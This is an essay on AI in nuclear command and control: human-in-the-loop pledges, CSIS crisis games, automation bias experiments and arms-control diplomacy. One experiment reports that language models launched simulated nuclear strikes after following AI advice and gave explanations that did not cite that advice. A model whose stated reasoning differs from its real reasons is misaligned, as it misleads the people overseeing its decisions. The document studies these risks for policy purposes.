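The closest thing to an experiment on these questions is a pair of crisis games that Williams's colleagues in the CSIS Futures Lab ran in early 2023 and described in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They led a fictional nuclear power, Green, whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple.

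The researchers randomly split the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that only one group was told how far Purple had built AI into its military and government. The players thought they faced a live opponent, but the researchers had scripted Purple to escalate in each of three rounds. Purple first put pressure on the ally, then launched a limited missile strike, and finally attacked Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bases with conventional weapons.

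CSIS's first main finding was that knowing about the rival's AI made no observable difference to overall strategy. Both groups mixed diplomacy, economic pressure and military moves, and both looked for ways to calm the crisis. They also did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

CSIS's other main conclusion was that countries will target particular parts of each other's battle networks (the sensors, data links and software that direct their forces) and will have to avoid blinding a nuclear rival when they do. Players who knew about Purple's AI leaned towards attacking the systems that supported its decisions, while those who didn't know preferred to hit its weapons. This difference was not statistically significant, so the conclusion depends heavily on what players said in discussion.

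Of the six comparisons between the groups that CSIS reports, one showed a statistically significant difference. In the last round, players who lacked information about Purple's AI chose stronger conventional attacks, reasoning that a heavy attack might end the crisis. But six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false positive.

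The games did not test Williams's ranking directly, because nobody fed the players false information, but some of what they said is relevant to it. In the group that knew about Purple's AI, experienced officials discussed spoofing the software that advised Purple's leaders, hoping to gain an advantage without causing escalation. Others worried that cutting Purple's communications might backfire, because its algorithms would then work from old data and give worse advice.

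The last round also resembled Acton's scenario, since Purple attacked satellites and radars that would matter in a nuclear war. Even the players who hit back hardest stayed below the nuclear threshold. That is mildly reassuring, but they were playing a game and choosing from a fixed list of options. With only 29 players, finding no difference in strategy is weak evidence that none exists. CSIS wants larger games with more players from outside the United States, and a version in which the rival has no AI.

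## What does Williams think human control of nuclear weapons requires?

Williams thinks a person must make any decision to use a nuclear weapon, and she wants governments to promise this publicly. She has said much less about the stages before that decision, when software may shape what the person believes.

In a one-sentence recommendation in 2021, Favaro and Williams asked NATO members to commit "individually and jointly" to keeping a human in the loop in nuclear decision-making. They did not say which steps count as decision-making or how to verify that governments kept the commitment. In the next sentence they urged NATO to combat disinformation, including in military intelligence, so they were aware that the human in the loop could be deceived.

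The following year, NATO's three nuclear powers, Britain, France and the United States, made a broader promise in a paper for the UN to maintain human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They called this long-standing policy, so the recommendation probably had little influence on it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that the paper does not mention AI. He adds that the US State Department put similar wording into a draft declaration on military AI, but the final version doesn't refer to nuclear weapons.

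### The 2025 debate

The promise leaves much open, as the debate that Williams moderated at CSIS on 24 January 2025 shows. The motion was that the United States should increase its reliance on AI "to enhance decision-making in its NC3 systems". Sarah Mineiro spoke for it and Paul Scharre against. Both wanted a person to make the final decision, so their disagreement was about using AI in everything that comes before it.

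Mineiro thought AI was suitable for almost all of NC3, except for automated authority to release nuclear weapons without human oversight. She argued that AI was already in the system, could give leaders more time, and could help the military plan, exercise and run war games. She admitted at the start that she was probably exaggerating a little for the sake of debate, and her position narrowed as she went on. She did not want AI to help devise the American response to an attack, and she thought it became less appropriate as the work moved from identifying a threat to deciding what to do about it.

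Mineiro also spoke of a human "on the loop". In military usage, that normally means someone who supervises an automated system and can step in to stop it, while a human in the loop has to approve the action. She clearly wanted a person to make the decision, but governments that confused the two phrases in an agreement could permit very different systems.

Scharre argued that people can stay in the loop and still cede their judgment to a machine. In 2003, the US military's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The operators were nominally in control, but they did not understand the highly automated system, and it failed in conditions that were new to it. Similarly, he argued, a driver who has let a self-driving car handle a motorway at 70 miles an hour can't realistically notice a fault and take over in a split second.

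By the end, the two agreed more than the motion suggested. Scharre accepted using AI to design computer chips, land aircraft and spot mobile missile launchers in images, but he still thought it would be terrible at predicting a surprise attack.

Williams took no side, and her contributions were mostly questions. She said that AI would influence nuclear decisions whether or not leaders realised it, and asked which of the risks "we can live with". When an audience member asked who should be accountable if AI fails, Mineiro replied that the person who makes the decision should be. Williams asked whether anyone would always know who that person was. Mineiro said that for an order to use nuclear weapons, you always know who has the authority.

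Williams then turned to the information behind the order, asking whether you could always trace who was ultimately responsible if AI had contributed to the decision and something went wrong. Mineiro said that this would not always be possible.

This is a significant concession because the phrase "human in the loop" tends to obscure the difference between accountability for an order and responsibility for the information behind it. The president is accountable for the order, but a false warning that led to it might come from the engineers who trained a model, the officials who approved it, or an adversary who tampered with its data. Engineers can usually work out why older software misled people, but Scharre said this was much harder with a neural network. He said AI that people could truly understand would be a "gamechanger", but that it was a long way off.

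In her closing remarks, Williams asked how much people should trust and rely on technology, "and when and where". She left the question open. Her questions suggest that she thinks human control involves more than a person giving final approval, but she has not listed its requirements.

### When people defer to the machine

Williams read out an anonymous question from the CSIS audience about how to counter automation bias when people must decide under uncertainty and time pressure. Mineiro said she had no easy answer and that the problem needed more study.

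Automation bias can defeat human control even when everyone follows the rules. The operator has the authority to reject the machine's advice but accepts it because it has usually been right or because checking it would take too long. Stanislav Petrov rejected a satellite system's warning in 1983 partly because he knew the system was new. If it had worked perfectly for twenty years, he might have found it much harder to call the warning a malfunction.

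A survey experiment for an undergraduate thesis put 113 participants in a situation much like Petrov's. They worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

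One group had only the indicators. The other two groups also saw a risk assessment, supposedly from a language model trained on military data, though the researcher controlled its content. The assessments were reliable in all four practice crises for one of these groups, but for the other, one wrongly reported a high risk when the indicators showed a low one. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look especially threatening, but the AI assessment put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

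| Group | Struck first in the fifth crisis | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI reliable in practice | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI that failed once in practice | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

(The numbers of people are worked out from the percentages and the total of 113.)

People who had seen only good advice were more than three times as likely to launch. They also rated the danger higher, even though the assessment was supposed to draw on the same indicators they could read themselves. Among those who had seen the AI fail once, the effect on launches disappeared.

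The result is only suggestive. Eleven members of the group with reliable AI struck, compared with about three if they had launched at the same rate as the group without it, so the main finding depends on about eight people. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise. Nearly one in eleven struck first without any AI advice, which suggests that people launch a nuclear attack more readily in a survey than they would in office. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so the participants may have been deferring to a trusted adviser rather than to a machine in particular.

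Real officials might be more careful, since they would know what was at stake. But they would also be under far more stress, and they might have relied on the tool for years rather than for four short exercises. Studies in aviation, medicine and military command have also found automation bias, so it would be surprising if nuclear officers did not show it too.

The most useful finding is probably that operators who practise with a tool that sometimes fails badly may keep checking it. But the fifth crisis tested only a misleading alarm, so the experiment doesn't show whether the participants would also dismiss a correct one. A nuclear commander would need to know that before adopting the training, because the always/never rule makes both mistakes unacceptable.

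The researcher also ran the experiment on two language models, both well out of date now. With reliable AI advice, GPT-3.5's launches in the fifth crisis rose from none to nine in ten runs, and GPT-4's from none to four. A military that used one model to check another could therefore get two answers that agree only because the second model followed the first. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation cited the warning data and did not mention the advice. Scharre had warned at the debate that a model's account of its reasoning may not be the real reason for its answer.

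### AI far from the launch decision

Petrov knew which system his warning came from, but Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries about leaders who don't know that AI has influenced them. He argues that AI in ordinary intelligence and military systems can create false confidence in the information that reaches nuclear decision-makers. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many more systems outside NC3 feed or could feed information into them.

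Suppose an image-recognition model counts more missile launchers than usual at an enemy base. An analyst asks a language model to summarise the week's reports, and the summary includes the count but not where it came from. An officer then tells the president that intelligence shows unusual activity. Nobody has put AI into NC3, and a person still makes every decision, but the president has no way to know he should question the count.

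Shanahan expects such errors to spread and compound as more systems use AI. He is also concerned about AI agents, which can act across networks without a person directing each step. He thinks it will be much harder to enforce limits on advanced agents than to give them a task.

He goes too far in writing that there was no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3. He also quotes STRATCOM's 2025 testimony that it would use AI to speed up decisions, and Mineiro had said months earlier that certified warning systems already used it. His argument about indirect influence doesn't depend on this claim. In a speech on 11 September 2026, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) said that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather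 than from AI with authority over the weapons.

Others have reached similar conclusions. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argued that none of the main efforts to reduce the risks of military AI dealt adequately with decision support. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, interviewed 32 experts for a study because its advisers were concerned that a human in the loop may be, in the words of NTI (2025), "necessary but insufficient". Isabelle Williams of NTI, who is not Heather Williams, asks what human control means if AI speeds up events so much that people have to rely on it to keep up.

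Shanahan's most practical proposal is that officials state explicitly whenever they have used generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. He also wants experts to map the ways AI could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and red teams, which act as attackers, to look for failures. They would need to do this before a crisis, because during one there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

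Disclosing the use of AI would partly answer Heather Williams's question about tracing responsibility, but it would do less to reduce automation bias. Many people in the survey experiment followed advice that they believed came from an AI. Labels and training would work better together, because operators can't apply what they have learned about a tool's failures unless they know when they are using it.

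In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams proposes regular independent reviews of everything that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. She notes that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but both assumptions may not hold for AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* calls for a common way to assess AI tools for hazards such as automation bias before they enter NC3. These proposals require more of a government than a human-in-the-loop pledge does, and a government could adopt them without waiting for its rivals.

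### Getting rivals to make the same promise

Heather Williams has put more effort into diplomacy than into internal safeguards. The pledge's main success came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the CSIS debate, Scharre called this "a huge diplomatic win" and said the next step was working out what it meant in practice.

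The statement is not binding, and it addresses the easiest part of the problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) says the statement responds to the fear that leaders would let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says governments have found that scenario relatively easy to disavow. Neither leader promised anything about AI in warning or intelligence.

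At the end of the debate, Williams suggested the pledge as a possible topic for new arms control talks, in which Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin had just signalled interest. She noted that Russia had historically been reluctant to sign one. In 2024, Williams had proposed a joint commitment by all five members of the P5 process, and said that four had already made one, alone or together, but did not name them. Her remark about Russia suggests that she counted China among the four, although Xi's statement with Biden came nine months after her proposal.

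The pledge's obvious weakness is that it is hard to verify. Williams acknowledged that arms control has relied heavily on counting weapons, and that digital capabilities "cannot be so easily 'counted'". She saw promise in agreements about behaviour instead, and gave the example of the American commitment in 2022 to stop destructive tests of missiles against satellites, which became a UN resolution with the support of 154 states. But an anti-satellite test leaves debris that other countries can see, whereas they can't see whether a Russian or American officer is free to reject a computer's advice, and no government is likely to let inspectors into its nuclear command system to find out. The pledge can still set a norm and give officials a reason to resist full automation at home, but it offers rivals little assurance.

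Williams also wanted regular places to discuss the harder questions. Her main proposals were:

- **P5 meetings (2020):** Williams wanted the five powers to discuss specific scenarios, such as cyber threats to command systems in space, hear from outside experts, and report their conclusions to other NPT members.
- **An expert commission (2020):** States without nuclear weapons would set up a body of government representatives, academics and people from industry to identify the risks and benefits of AI and other technologies.
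- **Confidence-building measures (2021):** Favaro and Williams hoped the P5 would agree on information-sharing and regular dialogue, perhaps along the lines of the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on avoiding incidents at sea.
- **An NPT working group (2024):** Williams proposed that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state, such as Britain and Mexico, lead a group on science and technology.

The commission and the working group would bring in private companies, which develop much of the technology and rarely attend NPT meetings. They would also give non-nuclear states a say in risks they can't control. But both bodies could only study and recommend, and states would still have to reveal something about their NC3 systems for the discussion to be specific.

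Progress in the P5 was already slow. In 2021, Favaro and Williams told Parliament that emerging technologies were regularly on its agenda. Three years later, Williams urged the P5 to discuss them "immediately" and warned that some of the five were not ready to discuss sensitive issues. The process had stalled in 2018 after Russia poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England, and she thought the war in Ukraine might now prevent serious talks.

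### After New START

On 2 February 2026, Williams made her clearest public statement on the pledge since the debate. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired three days later. In CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START*, she proposed that Trump meet Putin and Xi and agree on measures to reduce nuclear risks, including hotlines and keeping a human in the loop. She thought a leaders' meeting might tempt Xi, even though China has historically avoided anything resembling arms control. She did not mention AI. She also argued that the United States should diversify and expand its arsenal, so she saw the pledge as something rivals could agree on while they continued to compete.

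Williams has not focused on AI in NC3 in her recent writing. CSIS lists ten publications under her name between September 2025 and April 2026, and none has the subject in its title. The closest is about plutonium for reactors that could power AI data centres. A volume from her programme, CSIS (2025), includes a chapter by Andrew Fishberg on trust, blame and AI in nuclear arms control. She gave feedback on the volume.

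Her diplomatic proposals have fared badly. On the day New START expired, Trump called for experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) said no negotiations on new limits were under way, though CFR (2026) noted reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking. A week later, Williams signed a statement by American, British and French experts that was much gloomier than her own article. According to CSIS (2026), the statement said that neither Russia nor China seemed interested in real arms control in the near future, and that both had "little appetite" for working with the other P5 members on non-proliferation. The experts still wanted a more ambitious P5 agenda, but the items they named were transparency about nuclear doctrines and a network for young professionals.

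The NPT review conference closed in May 2026 without a consensus document, even after its chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. There is no public sign that governments have set up the commission or the working group. A few willing states could still start the working group, because Williams's proposal does not require every NPT member to join.

Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI than about nuclear arms control in general. It argues that militaries adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years. Much of AI is also commercial, so negotiators could refer to public testing standards without exposing secret programmes. In September 2026, Shanahan hoped that an upcoming meeting between Trump and Xi would start turning the Biden-Xi principle into concrete measures. But according to Perry World House, governments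 have not yet formally committed to keeping AI from making launch decisions.
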